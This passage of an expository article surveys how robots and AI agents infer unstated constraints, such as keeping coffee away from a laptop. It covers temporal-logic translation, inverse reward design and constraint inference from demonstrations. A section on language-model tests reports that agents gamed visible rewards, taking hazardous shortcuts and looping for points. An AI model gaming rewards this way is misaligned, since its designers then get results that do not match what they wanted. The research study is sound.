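# Filling Gaps in Underspecified Tasks with Learned Defaults, Norms and Demonstrations

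## What does an underspecified command leave out?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, a command is underspecified when it omits a condition the user wants, so a machine can follow the words exactly and still do something the user would reject. People give such commands all the time, mostly without noticing. Research on the problem looks for ways to infer the missing condition and add it to the task as a default, which applies unless the user says otherwise.

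Suppose a person hands a mobile robot a full mug and says, "Bring the coffee to the desk." The shortest route passes over a low table with an open laptop on it. The robot could carry the mug over the laptop without hitting it, but most people would want it to go around because coffee spills, and hardly anyone would think to mention this. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same scene: a robot arm must not carry a cup of water above a laptop, though it may carry a dry sponge there. The laptop can be detected with a camera, but the rule has to come from another source.

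### The command as a formula

Some robots plan from a formal specification, because a planner can then compute a controller that satisfies the specification by construction. These specifications are often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes what must hold over time. LTL formulas are built from propositions, each true or false at any moment. For example, *desk* is true when the mug is at the desk, and *laptop* is true when the mug is above the laptop. The operator F means "at some point" and G means "at every point". So F desk requires the mug to reach the desk eventually, and G not laptop forbids it from ever being above the laptop.

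A trace is one complete sequence of states, written here as the propositions that hold at each step. Let the short route take four steps, two of them over the laptop, and let a detour take seven. With empty braces for a moment when neither proposition holds, the short trip gives this trace:

{ }, { }, {laptop}, {laptop}, {desk}, {desk}, …

The detour's trace is seven empty sets, then {desk} at every later step. A faithful translation of the command is F desk, which accepts both traces because *desk* becomes true in both. The person would have endorsed (F desk) and (G not laptop), which accepts only the detour. F desk doesn't favour the laptop route either. The preference for short trips comes from the planner, which picks the shortest trace that the formula accepts.

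*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) counts a translation as correct when it accepts exactly the same traces as the formula the user intended. By that standard F desk is wrong, even though it captures every word of the command. The planner's guarantee covers only the formula the planner received, so the robot is guaranteed to reach the desk, but nothing is guaranteed about the laptop.

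Translation itself has improved a great deal. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Lang2LTL, an early translator built on large language models. It finds the phrases that refer to landmarks, swaps them for letters, translates the simplified sentence ("Go to A, but only after visiting B") and puts the landmarks back. It worked on maps of 21 cities without retraining, but it needed a map that already listed the landmarks.

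*Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models* (Quartey, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) presents LIMP, a system that doesn't need a prepared map. LIMP detects the objects an instruction names, picks out the right one from a description such as "the whiteboard in front of it", and puts the planned steps into plain English so that the user can correct them. Schön and colleagues made a translator small enough for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and designed it so that every output is a well-formed formula. They compared it with two large general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The large models' output was equivalent to the reference formula for 97.2 and 96.2 percent of commands for a mine rover, and for 74.0 and 73.3 percent of sentences with deeply nested conditions.

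None of this addresses the laptop. The reference formulas in such benchmarks formalise only what the sentences state, so a translator with a perfect score would still return F desk. LIMP's plain-English check covers the objects and steps in the instruction, so a user who forgot to mention the laptop will not find it there. In one of LIMP's demonstrations the robot keeps clear of another robot, but the instruction told it to "watch out".

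### The same omission in a reward function

Other robots work from a reward. The standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, here a number for each state. The robot looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Designers often build the reward from features, which are measured properties of a state, and give each feature a weight:

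r(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₖfₖ(s)

In the coffee example, suppose the robot gets 10 points for reaching the desk and loses 1 point for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and scores 6, while the detour takes 7 and scores 3, so the robot goes over the laptop. Two steps of the short route are above the laptop, so adding a feature with weight −3 for each such step lowers that route's score to 0. The detour still scores 3, and the robot goes around. Any penalty above 1.5 per step would have been enough. A designer who never thought of the laptop has in effect set the penalty to zero, because each route's score is the same whether a feature is left out or given weight zero.

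Rewards and formulas do differ in how strictly they constrain the robot. A weight of −3 is a soft constraint, which the robot may trade against other aims. If the only detour took eleven steps, it would score −1, and the robot would cross the laptop instead. G not laptop is a hard constraint, so the robot may not cross the laptop however much distance that would save.

A feature's weight can be zero because the feature doesn't matter or because the designer forgot it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated an arm that carries coffee past a laptop, a person and some clutter, including an apple. Four features matter: the distance to the laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person and how upright the cup stays. If a designer forgets the laptop, it gets a weight of zero, just like the apple, which is irrelevant, and the weights alone don't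 show which zero is an oversight. Merker and colleagues therefore give the robot different beliefs in the two cases. If earlier teaching neglected a feature, the robot's belief is spread evenly over all weights, while for an irrelevant feature it concentrates near zero. Telling an oversight from real indifference is the main problem in much of the work on inferring defaults.

### Why choosing between readings does not help

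Suppose the office has two desks. The command is then ambiguous because its words fit either desk, and it is fair to ask which one is meant. A translator can offer F desk-A and F desk-B as candidate readings, and choosing one resolves the ambiguity.

Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, built a translator that keeps the alternatives open. Their example is "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Leaving aside the time limit, it has at least two translations:

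- (F B) or ((F C) and (G not A)), where the avoidance applies only to the trip to C
- (F (B or C)) and (G not A), where it applies to the whole task

A robot that goes through A to reach B satisfies the upper formula but violates the lower one. The translator parses the sentence in several ways and uses fixed templates to build a formula from each parse. For example, "reach X" becomes F X and "avoid X" becomes G not X. It then merges duplicates and scores the remaining formulas for plausibility. A user could compare sample routes for the remaining formulas before the robot moves.

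No word in the coffee command triggers the template for avoidance, so the same procedure produces no candidate containing G not laptop. F desk-A and F desk-B both accept a trace that crosses the laptop. When every candidate accepts the bad trace, choosing among them cannot exclude it, so the missing condition has to come from outside the sentence.

Definitions of underspecification vary somewhat. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from ambiguity and call a problem underspecified when the available information leaves more than one possible answer. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the word for requests that lack something the task needs to succeed. Both definitions fit a sum with a missing number better than they fit the laptop example, because the coffee command contains everything the robot needs to act.

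Pu and colleagues found gaps like the one in the laptop example when they deleted pieces of well-specified tasks to build a benchmark. Without its age range, a request for all users between 18 and 34 becomes a request for all users, which an agent can carry out but which isn't what the user wanted. In such cases the agent reaches the same wrong end state on every trial and shows no sign of trouble. The team discarded 18 of 233 shortened tasks from a simulated software company for this reason, calling them "new tasks". That is reasonable in a benchmark about when to ask questions, but the discarded tasks are the interesting ones for studying gaps like the laptop's.

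### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described an earlier form of this difficulty in logic-based AI. The frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, one for painting an object and one for moving it. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules yield its new position but not its new colour, because they don't rule out that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties require almost M × N axioms. Ten actions and a hundred properties need nearly a thousand.

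The solution was itself a default, the "common sense law of inertia": an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because adding premises never removes an earlier conclusion, so researchers developed logics in which it can. The technical problem is now more or less solved, but philosophers still argue about the wider problem of how a reasoner could work out which of the many things it knows are relevant to its task.

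Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, applied the idea to rewards. A reward usually covers what to do, and its author easily forgets the much larger set of things not to do. In their example, Alice sends a robot to a purple door and does not mention the vase in the way. They suggest that people forget these preferences because the world already satisfies them. People rarely list things that are fine as they are, such as an unbroken vase or a dry laptop.

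The parallel is limited because the law of inertia describes what will happen, not what people care about. A robot could predict correctly that a spill would ruin the laptop and still have no penalty for spills in its reward. Penalising all change isn't enough either, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the penalty also falls on effects that people want. And if the mug passes over the laptop without spilling, the laptop doesn't change at all, though there was still a risk of a spill, which is the reason for G not laptop.

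Even a careful user would struggle to write down every condition, because the conditions depend on what the robot carries and what is nearby, and one pair of objects can need several. For a cup of water near a laptop, Brunke and colleagues list three: do not pass above the laptop, be cautious around it, and do not tilt the cup. They distinguish twelve spatial relations, such as above, under and around. With twenty portable objects and thirty things to keep clear of, the user would have to decide on 20 × 30 × 12 = 7,200 combinations, not counting conditions on speed or tilt.

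### Goals, context and constraints

Constraints are only one kind of content that a command can lack. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, a benchmark of 48 computer tasks, separate gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints, and let each be either ambiguous or missing. (They use "underspecification" for both, which is wider than the sense above.) Applied to the coffee, their scheme looks like this:

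| Kind | What it covers | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result the user wants | "Get the coffee ready for the meeting": brew it or deliver it? | "Do something about the coffee" |
| Context | The objects, places and facts needed to get there | "Bring the coffee to the desk", in a room with two desks | "Bring Maria her coffee", with no word on where she sits |
| Constraint | What the robot may and may not do on the way | "Bring the coffee to the desk, and be careful near the equipment" | "Bring the coffee to the desk", with a laptop on the route |

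The original command appears twice because it has more than one kind of gap. The boundaries between kinds are partly a matter of taste. Pu and colleagues, for example, use four categories, with a separate one for inputs such as files and data sources.

Most defaults in this literature are constraints. One likely reason is that the other gaps are easier to notice. A robot with no goal, or with no idea where Maria sits, tends to stall or go looking, whereas agents in AM-BENCH usually finished the job when a constraint was missing, but broke the constraint. Constraints are probably also easier to guess, since nearly everyone wants coffee kept away from laptops, while where Maria sits is a fact about one office. In one exception, from a test environment by Shah and colleagues, a robot with no stated task infers from apples in a basket that it should pick more.

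A condition missing from a command has to come from other evidence, and researchers have tried four sources. The first is the objective a designer wrote down, which a robot can use as evidence of the designer's intent and the situations the designer had in mind. Demonstrations, which are recorded examples of people carrying out a task, can reveal a constraint when someone takes a longer route for no stated reason. The setting also provides evidence through the state people have left it in and through its norms, the rules that people there follow and expect others to follow. Finally, language models have learned from human writing that liquids should be kept away from electronics, and a robot can query one about which combinations of objects are unsafe.

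## What does a stated objective reveal about what its author wanted?

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for treating the reward a designer wrote down, called the proxy reward, as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot cannot observe what the designer wants, which the paper calls the true objective.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to cross lawns and dirt paths. She rewards it for reaching a target quickly and penalises it for driving on grass. Later the robot encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava because none of the places she had in mind contained any, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

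### From the proxy back to the true objective

Inverse reward design assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward the better the resulting behaviour scores on the true objective in the environment the proxy was meant for. The assumption doesn't extend to other environments, so Alice's reward is good evidence of what she wants on lawns and paths but no evidence about lava.

To put this in a formula, let w be a candidate for the true weights, w̃ the weights of the proxy, and M̃ the design world, which is an MDP without a reward. A robot that plans with w̃ in M̃ will take certain routes. Let f̃ stand for the average feature totals along those routes, such as the number of steps and the number of steps on grass. Their true value is the weighted sum w·f̃. The chance that the designer writes w̃ is then

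P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(β w·f̃) / Z(w)

The number β describes how good the designer is at the job. At β = 0 every proxy is equally likely, and as β grows the designer almost always picks one of the best. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Bayes' rule turns the model around and gives the posterior:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w)

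Here P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief before it saw the proxy. The proxy's weights matter only through the routes they produce in the design world. If two possible true objectives give every available route in that world the same value, the proxy is no evidence for one over the other, even if one has exactly the same weights as the proxy.

### The coffee robot in a new office

Suppose the designer tuned the coffee robot in an office where no route passes over a laptop. The proxy is the earlier reward of 10 points for reaching the desk and −1 per step, with no laptop penalty. The robot considers two possible true objectives, which are identical except that one has no laptop penalty and the other deducts 10 points for each step above a laptop.

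The robot would have spent zero steps above a laptop whatever proxy the designer had written. The laptop penalty is therefore multiplied by zero in w·f̃ and in every term of Z(w), so the proxy is equally likely whether or not the true objective includes the penalty. The posterior equals the prior, so a robot that gave the penalty a 40 percent chance before reading the proxy still gives it 40 percent afterwards.

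Now the robot moves to a smaller office, where the short route to the desk takes 2 steps, one of them above a laptop, and the detour takes 5. If the penalty of 10 for passing above a laptop has probability p, the short route has an expected cost of 2 + 10p and the detour has a cost of 5, so a robot that plans by expected value takes the detour once p exceeds 0.3. Worst-case planning compares the routes under the least favourable objective still considered possible. Under that objective, the short route costs 12 and the detour 5, so the robot takes the detour at any probability above zero.

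The proxy did not affect p. The method shows only that the laptop weight is open, because the designer never had reason to think about it. The prior determines whether the weight is likely to be a penalty. If the prior treats all unfamiliar objects alike, the robot will avoid a stack of coasters as carefully as a laptop. The knowledge that coffee ruins laptops but not coasters has to come from another source.

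### Silence with the laptop in view

The result changes if the design office did have a laptop on the short route. Suppose it had the same layout, with routes of 2 and 5 steps, and the designer still left the laptop out of the reward. For simplicity, assume the designer chooses between two proxies. One has no laptop penalty and sends the robot over the laptop, and the other has a large penalty and sends it around.

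If the true penalty is 0, the first proxy leads to a true score of −2 and the second to −5. If the true penalty is 10, the scores are −12 and −5. With β = 1, a designer who doesn't mind the laptop omits the penalty with probability 0.95, and one who does mind omits it with probability 0.0009. A robot that began 90 percent sure of the penalty is less than 1 percent sure after seeing it omitted. The omission is strong evidence against the constraint here because a designer who cared would almost certainly have added the penalty.

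The strength of this evidence depends on β. With β = 0.1, which describes a rather careless designer, the same omission lowers the probability only from 0.90 to 0.84, and even the expected-value planner still takes the detour. So the robot needs information about what the design world contained and how carefully the designer checked the results. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take both as given. They also concede that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes, such as forgetting the same hazard every time.

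### Why the posterior is hard to compute

Dividing by Z(w) compares the proxy with the alternatives. Without this division, the robot would favour any candidate objective that scores every route highly, because every proxy looks good under such an objective. Dividing cancels this advantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a feature throughout the design world therefore leaves the posterior unchanged.

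The sum is hard to compute because it runs over all possible proxies, and each term requires the robot to solve a planning problem. With continuous weights there are infinitely many terms. One approximation is to draw a finite sample of proxies, plan a route with each and add up their terms. The team found that including the candidate w in the sample helped.

The other approximation replaces the proxy with imagined demonstrations. The robot plans with the proxy in the design world, records the feature totals f̃, and treats them as if a person had given β demonstrations with exactly those totals. It then runs inverse reinforcement learning, the standard family of methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations. Z(w) becomes a sum over routes, raised to the power β, so the robot no longer has to plan with every alternative proxy. The better the designer is assumed to be, the more demonstrations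 the method uses. Replacing the proxy this way loses little, because the model only ever used the proxy's behaviour in the design world.

### Worst-case planning needs a reference point

Maximising expected reward under the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights. A 10 percent chance of a 10-point penalty counts the same as a guaranteed 1-point penalty, which discards most of what the robot has learned about its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot sample several sets of weights from the posterior and choose the route whose lowest score across those sets is highest.

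The robot works from a sample, which may miss a very unlikely penalty. In the office where the designer ignored a laptop in plain view, the penalty had a probability of about 0.0085. Ten draws would include it about 8 percent of the time, and a hundred draws about 58 percent. Using a larger sample therefore in effect makes the robot more cautious.

Unlike expected-value planning, worst-case planning also depends on where the scale has its zero. The next table scores the two routes in the new office (ignoring the 10 points for arrival) and then subtracts the score of a reference trip under the same objective. Each cell gives the score with a penalty of 0, then with a penalty of 10.

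| Reference trip | Short route | Detour | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2, −12 | −5, −5 | Detour |
| The short route itself | 0, 0 | −3, +7 | Short route |
| A design-time trip of 3 steps with no laptop | +1, −9 | −2, −2 | Detour |

When the short route is the baseline, it scores zero whatever the true objective is, so it looks perfectly safe. The detour could score 3 points lower, so the robot carries the coffee over the laptop, even though nothing about the office has changed.

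Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the starting state counts as zero, the robot tends to stay put when it is very unsure. If the average feature totals from the design world count as zero, it tries to reproduce the kind of trip it would have made there. The third option compares a route with all the other routes in the new world. The design-world average worked best in a preliminary comparison, which they think is probably because the new maps resembled the old ones. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

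They also found it much safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trip. If a trip involves both a laptop and a sleeping dog, the whole-trip worst case includes heavy penalties for both only if a single draw has both. If the worst case is taken at each step, one draw can supply the laptop penalty and another the dog penalty.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) uses a milder form of caution, subtracting the variance of a route's reward from its expected value. In the coffee example, the short route's reward has a variance of 100p(1 − p), so the robot would take the detour once p exceeds about 0.028. The threshold is zero for worst-case planning and 0.3 for expected value. In the paper's experiments, the robot took very safe routes while it was still unsure of the true reward, so it collected much less reward.

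A more basic drawback, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, is that a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Their robot would steer around an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. In an office, it might refuse to use a new ramp that would make every delivery easier. The user's condition was only about the laptop, and a rule against anything new is a crude substitute for it.

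### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world based on Alice's robot. The design map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test map was 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. They compared how often different robots entered lava. One robot maximised the proxy, and the others used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, each with a different approximation of Z(w).

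In the simplest version, the robot had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The design map contained no lava, so any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour on it. The inverse reward design robot kept the whole range of lava weights in its posterior and went around the lava, while the literal robot tended to go straight through it.

A related test gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched everywhere on the design map. On the test map, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. If the proxy relied on the first sensor, a robot that followed it literally could end up on the lava. A proxy that relied on the second would have worked just as well during design, so the inverse reward design robot considered both possibilities and headed for the target that both sensors identified.

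An indicator for an unforeseen hazard is a convenient thing to have, and real robots often lack one. In the harder tests, each terrain type instead produced readings of 50 numbers, drawn from its own probability distribution. The proxy was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers built it in two ways:

- **Raw observations.** They took 1,000 samples of the three known terrains and fitted a linear function from the 50 numbers to the reward.
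- **Classifier outputs.** They trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and attached the rewards to its labels.

With raw observations, the results were close to those with indicators. The robot had no concept of lava, but lava's readings differed from anything on the design map, and the proxy didn't determine how to value that difference. Some weights in the posterior therefore gave lava cells very low reward. In principle, a coffee robot without a laptop detector could avoid a laptop in the same way, as long as its measurements distinguish a laptop from an empty table.

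All the methods did worse with the classifier. It had no label for lava, so it had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as a target, giving the literal robot a reason to go there. Inverse reward design also had a harder inference problem, because it had to infer both a linear reward that explained the behaviour and the uncertainty in that reward from the classifier's labels. These labels can hide the novelty that the method depends on. If an office robot's vision system labels laptops as "table", the input contains nothing unfamiliar to make the posterior uncertain.

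No human designers took part in the experiments. The researchers drew proxies at random for the simple tests and set the rewards themselves for the harder ones. The experiments therefore show that the inference works if designers behave as the model assumes, but they don't test whether designers do behave that way.

### Asking the designer

When a stated objective doesn't mention a feature, that feature's weight can be left completely open, so an obvious next step is to ask the author about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks a $7 nonstop flight. It never wrongly picked an overnight flight while she was watching, so she never thought to penalise overnight flights,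 and on the next trip it books one.

With standard inverse reward design, the assistant learns from her final reward only that the $7 flight was best. In the active version, it offers her a small set of rewards and asks which she prefers. In the example, one reward would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. She likes both less than the $7 flight, but choosing the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. The assistant asks the question that it expects to be most informative about the true objective, then updates its posterior with the same formula as before.

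Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on two tasks, choosing flights with 20 features and moving around a grid with 20 objects. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than standard inverse reward design, and selecting the questions improved the results further. But they point out that the method cannot learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment. In an office without laptops, every laptop penalty leads to the same route, so Alice's answer cannot depend on which penalty she wants.

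One remedy is to use more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment, and the method multiplies the resulting likelihoods. The proxy for an office without laptops is equally likely under every laptop penalty, so only offices with laptops affect the estimate of that penalty.

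Thirty people tried the method on grid worlds, and 60 tried it on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Designing a reward for each environment separately took 51.4 percent less time on average than tuning one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8 percent less regret (the reward lost relative to the best possible behaviour) in new environments. Follow-up studies found the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem, and with only two, the trade-offs were easy under either method.

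The grid-world study also gives some evidence that inverse reward design works on rewards written by real people, because applying it to the jointly tuned rewards lowered their regret. But the participants were copying a route that the researchers had shown them, so the study measured how well people can express a preference they have in front of them, not how often they forget something like the laptop. Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the proxies are independent once the true objective is fixed, so if a designer makes the single mistake of overlooking laptops in ten offices, the formula treats it as ten separate signs of indifference.

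He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, go further and have the robot propose the environments. After the designer writes each proxy reward, the robot looks for a new environment where it would learn the most about the true objective from the designer's next proxy. In tests with simulated designers and a simulated car that had to merge into the leftmost lane, this method did better than choosing environments at random or picking the most crowded roads. Some of its most useful proposals looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the current reward made the car crash.

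Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Their final rewards led to the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the robot had chosen the environments. The robot also found near misses that broke none of the seven rules the researchers used for scoring, so a search for rule violations alone would have missed them.

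For the coffee robot, this would mean simulating an office with a laptop on the short route and showing it to the designer before deployment. The designer could then add a laptop feature, and He and Dragan describe how to recompute the posterior with the new feature included. But this only works if the simulator can put laptops on tables. The method assumes a large supply of realistic environments, and He and Dragan call obtaining one an open problem. If the person who builds the simulator forgets to include laptops, the robot can't ask the designer about them.

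In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also argue on theoretical grounds against relying on an objective fixed in advance. They derive a lower bound on how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs in case some turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest terabytes per outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

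The main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another, which is hard to reconcile with common sense. Someone who knows that coffee is bad for one laptop knows that it is bad for all laptops. Marklund and colleagues also analyse a case where knowledge about one outcome applies to similar ones, and argue that the total would still be prohibitive. They suggest letting the agent update its objective as it works, partly by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of.

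### If the objective is a sentence or a formula

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare inverse reward design to pragmatics, the study of how context adds to the literal meaning of words. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would normally have said so. In this comparison, the reward designer is the speaker and the proxy reward she chose is her statement.

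*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) covers both cases with one equation. A person chooses one option from a set, and a "grounding" maps each option to robot behaviour. The probability of a choice grows exponentially with the true reward of that behaviour, as in inverse reward design. A proxy reward maps to the routes a robot takes when it plans with that reward, and a sentence maps to a random draw from all the routes the sentence permits. This carries over easily to LTL, because an LTL formula already defines the set of traces it accepts.

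Suppose the speaker says "Bring the coffee to the desk", or F desk, in the new office with the laptop in view. Only the two routes are available, β = 1, and the prior probability of the 10-point penalty is 0.90. To interpret the command, the robot needs to know what else the speaker could have said and how she expected it to respond. The table covers three possibilities, each with one longer sentence as the alternative.

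| What the speaker expects after the plain command | What she could have added | Probability of the penalty after the plain command |
|---|---|---|
| Either route, at random | "Keep off the laptop" | 0.24 |
| The shortest route | "Keep off the laptop" | 0.009 |
| The detour, because the robot avoids laptops anyway | "Over the laptop is fine" | 0.995 |

The first row uses the grounding that Jeon and colleagues propose for language. The second describes a speaker who knows that the planner picks the shortest accepted trace, and it gives the same result as a reward designer who saw the laptop and left it out. In the last row, the speaker takes the constraint for granted and would mention it only to cancel it, so her silence is evidence that she wants it. Defaults are supposed to work this way, and most people probably talk to one another this way too, although someone who has programmed the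 robot may know not to expect it to interpret silence like this.

So the same words can be evidence for or against the constraint, depending on what the speaker believes about the robot. The observation model accounts for this belief because it uses the designer's expectation of how the robot will act. In Lavaland that expectation was correct by construction, but an office worker's beliefs about a robot are much harder to know.

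The robot also has to know which situations the speaker was thinking of. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, using simulated teachers and learners in a mushroom-foraging task. Teachers that considered only the learner's current patch tended to name a mushroom to pick, while those that also considered future patches described which features make a mushroom good or bad. A learner that knew how far ahead the teacher was thinking could infer more from an utterance than its literal meaning and did better in later patches.

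When the teacher was thinking only of the present patch but the learner assumed a longer horizon, the learner overgeneralised and did worse than one that took the words literally. Inferring the horizon together with the reward avoided most of this risk but led to more cautious conclusions. The coffee robot has a similar problem. The speaker's silence about the laptop may be informative if she was looking at the table, but not if she called from another room, in which case the probability stays at 0.90.

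A robot may also remain unsure which formula the person meant. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) represents a task as a belief over several LTL formulas and defines four criteria for satisfying that belief. In the coffee example, the belief would be split between `F desk` and `(F desk) and (G not laptop)`. This is analogous to planning with a posterior over reward weights.

### Tests with language models

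Recent work on language models uses the terms "proxy" and "true objective" more than it uses the inference from one to the other. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a proxy reward and the user's intent as the true reward. The difference between them includes requirements the user never stated and alternatives the user rejected without recording why. On this view, an agent that follows the prompt literally but violates the intent is exploiting a faulty reward.

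Other studies address related problems. *RDA* (2026) treats reward design as a search for a reward that makes a robot follow an instruction, and takes that instruction as the standard of success. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to infer reward functions, written as code, from expert demonstrations. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) limits how hard a system optimises an imperfect reward, without trying to infer what the reward's author wanted.

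Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four models released in 2025 on small grid puzzles in which the visible reward can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the reward. In one puzzle, all four models took a shortcut through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of visible reward on that puzzle and a hidden score of 13.39.

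In another puzzle, the designers wanted a boat to complete laps, but the boat could also collect reward by moving back and forth. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The model's reasoning version reached 48.42 with no stated goal, apparently because it worked out the purpose from the layout. This suggests that a capable model can sometimes infer from the environment what a designer wanted. It doesn't show whether the model can draw the right conclusion from what a stated objective leaves out.

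*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports an informal example that does start from a stated objective. Its author told a model to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the model recognised that the goal did not override saving lives and preventing suffering. This is encouraging, but it is a single prompt about a conflict that nearly everyone would notice. A model could also respond this way by relying on general moral knowledge, without considering what the person who set the goal wanted.

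None of these studies tests the central prediction of inverse reward design, which is that the meaning of an omission depends on the world the designer was looking at. An experiment could vary that world by giving a model the coffee robot's reward and describing the office it was written for, with a laptop on the short route in half the trials and no laptop in the rest. The model would then plan a delivery past a laptop in a new office. If it reasons as the method does, it should be more willing to cross the laptop when the designer had seen one and left it out of the reward.

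## What can demonstrations reveal about unstated constraints?

People often follow conditions they would never think to write down. Someone who tells a robot only to bring the coffee to the desk will usually walk around the laptop when she carries a full mug herself. A recording of that walk is evidence about the missing condition, because if she could have taken a shorter route and didn't, a constraint probably ruled it out.

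Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers a complete reward function from behavior such as the walk. Scobee and Sastry assume instead that the robot already has a simple reward, such as minus the distance travelled, and they search for the hard constraints that best explain why people depart from the behavior this reward favors. This suits the coffee robot, whose designer knew how to penalize distance and forgot only the laptop.

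### How a ban explains a detour

The method models a person's choice of route in the same way that inverse reward design models a designer's choice of proxy. With β set to 1, a person takes a route ξ with probability

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where R(ξ) is the route's total reward and the sum Z now runs over every available route. A constraint C removes routes from the sum, which shrinks Z to Z(C). For N independent demonstrations, the probability becomes

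P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)ᴺ

as long as no demonstration breaks C. If one does, the probability is zero. The top of the fraction is the same for every constraint, so the best constraint makes Z(C) as small as possible while still allowing everything people did. In other words, it removes the routes that people would most probably have taken without it.

Suppose an office has three routes to the desk. Counting only effort, the route over the laptop is worth −2, the route over a carpet −3 and the long way around both −5. One person carrying a mug to the desk walks over the carpet. The table gives the rounded probability of each route under four possible sets of bans.

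| What the person may not do | Laptop route | Carpet route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forbidden | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Pass over the laptop | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Take the long route | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Either of these | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Banning the laptop route raises the probability of the demonstration from 0.26 to 0.88, because most people would otherwise have gone that way. Banning the long route raises it only to 0.27, because hardly anyone would have taken it anyway. The carpet can't have been banned, because the person walked on it.

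The carpet trip is about 3.4 times as probable with the laptop ban as without it, and each further carpet trip multiplies the evidence by 3.4 again. The robot in the earlier example gave a laptop penalty a 40 percent chance and learned nothing more from its proxy reward. If it gave a laptop ban the same 40 percent, one carpet trip would raise that to 69 percent and three would raise it to 96 percent. (Scobee and Sastry themselves start with equal probabilities for all constraint sets, so only the demonstrations count.)

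### Why the search needs a stopping rule

In the table's last row, the demonstration has a probability of 1. Banning a place that no demonstrator visited can only remove terms from Z, so it never makes the demonstrations less likely. Without some limit on bans, the best explanation of any set of demonstrations is that everything the demonstrators didn't do is forbidden.

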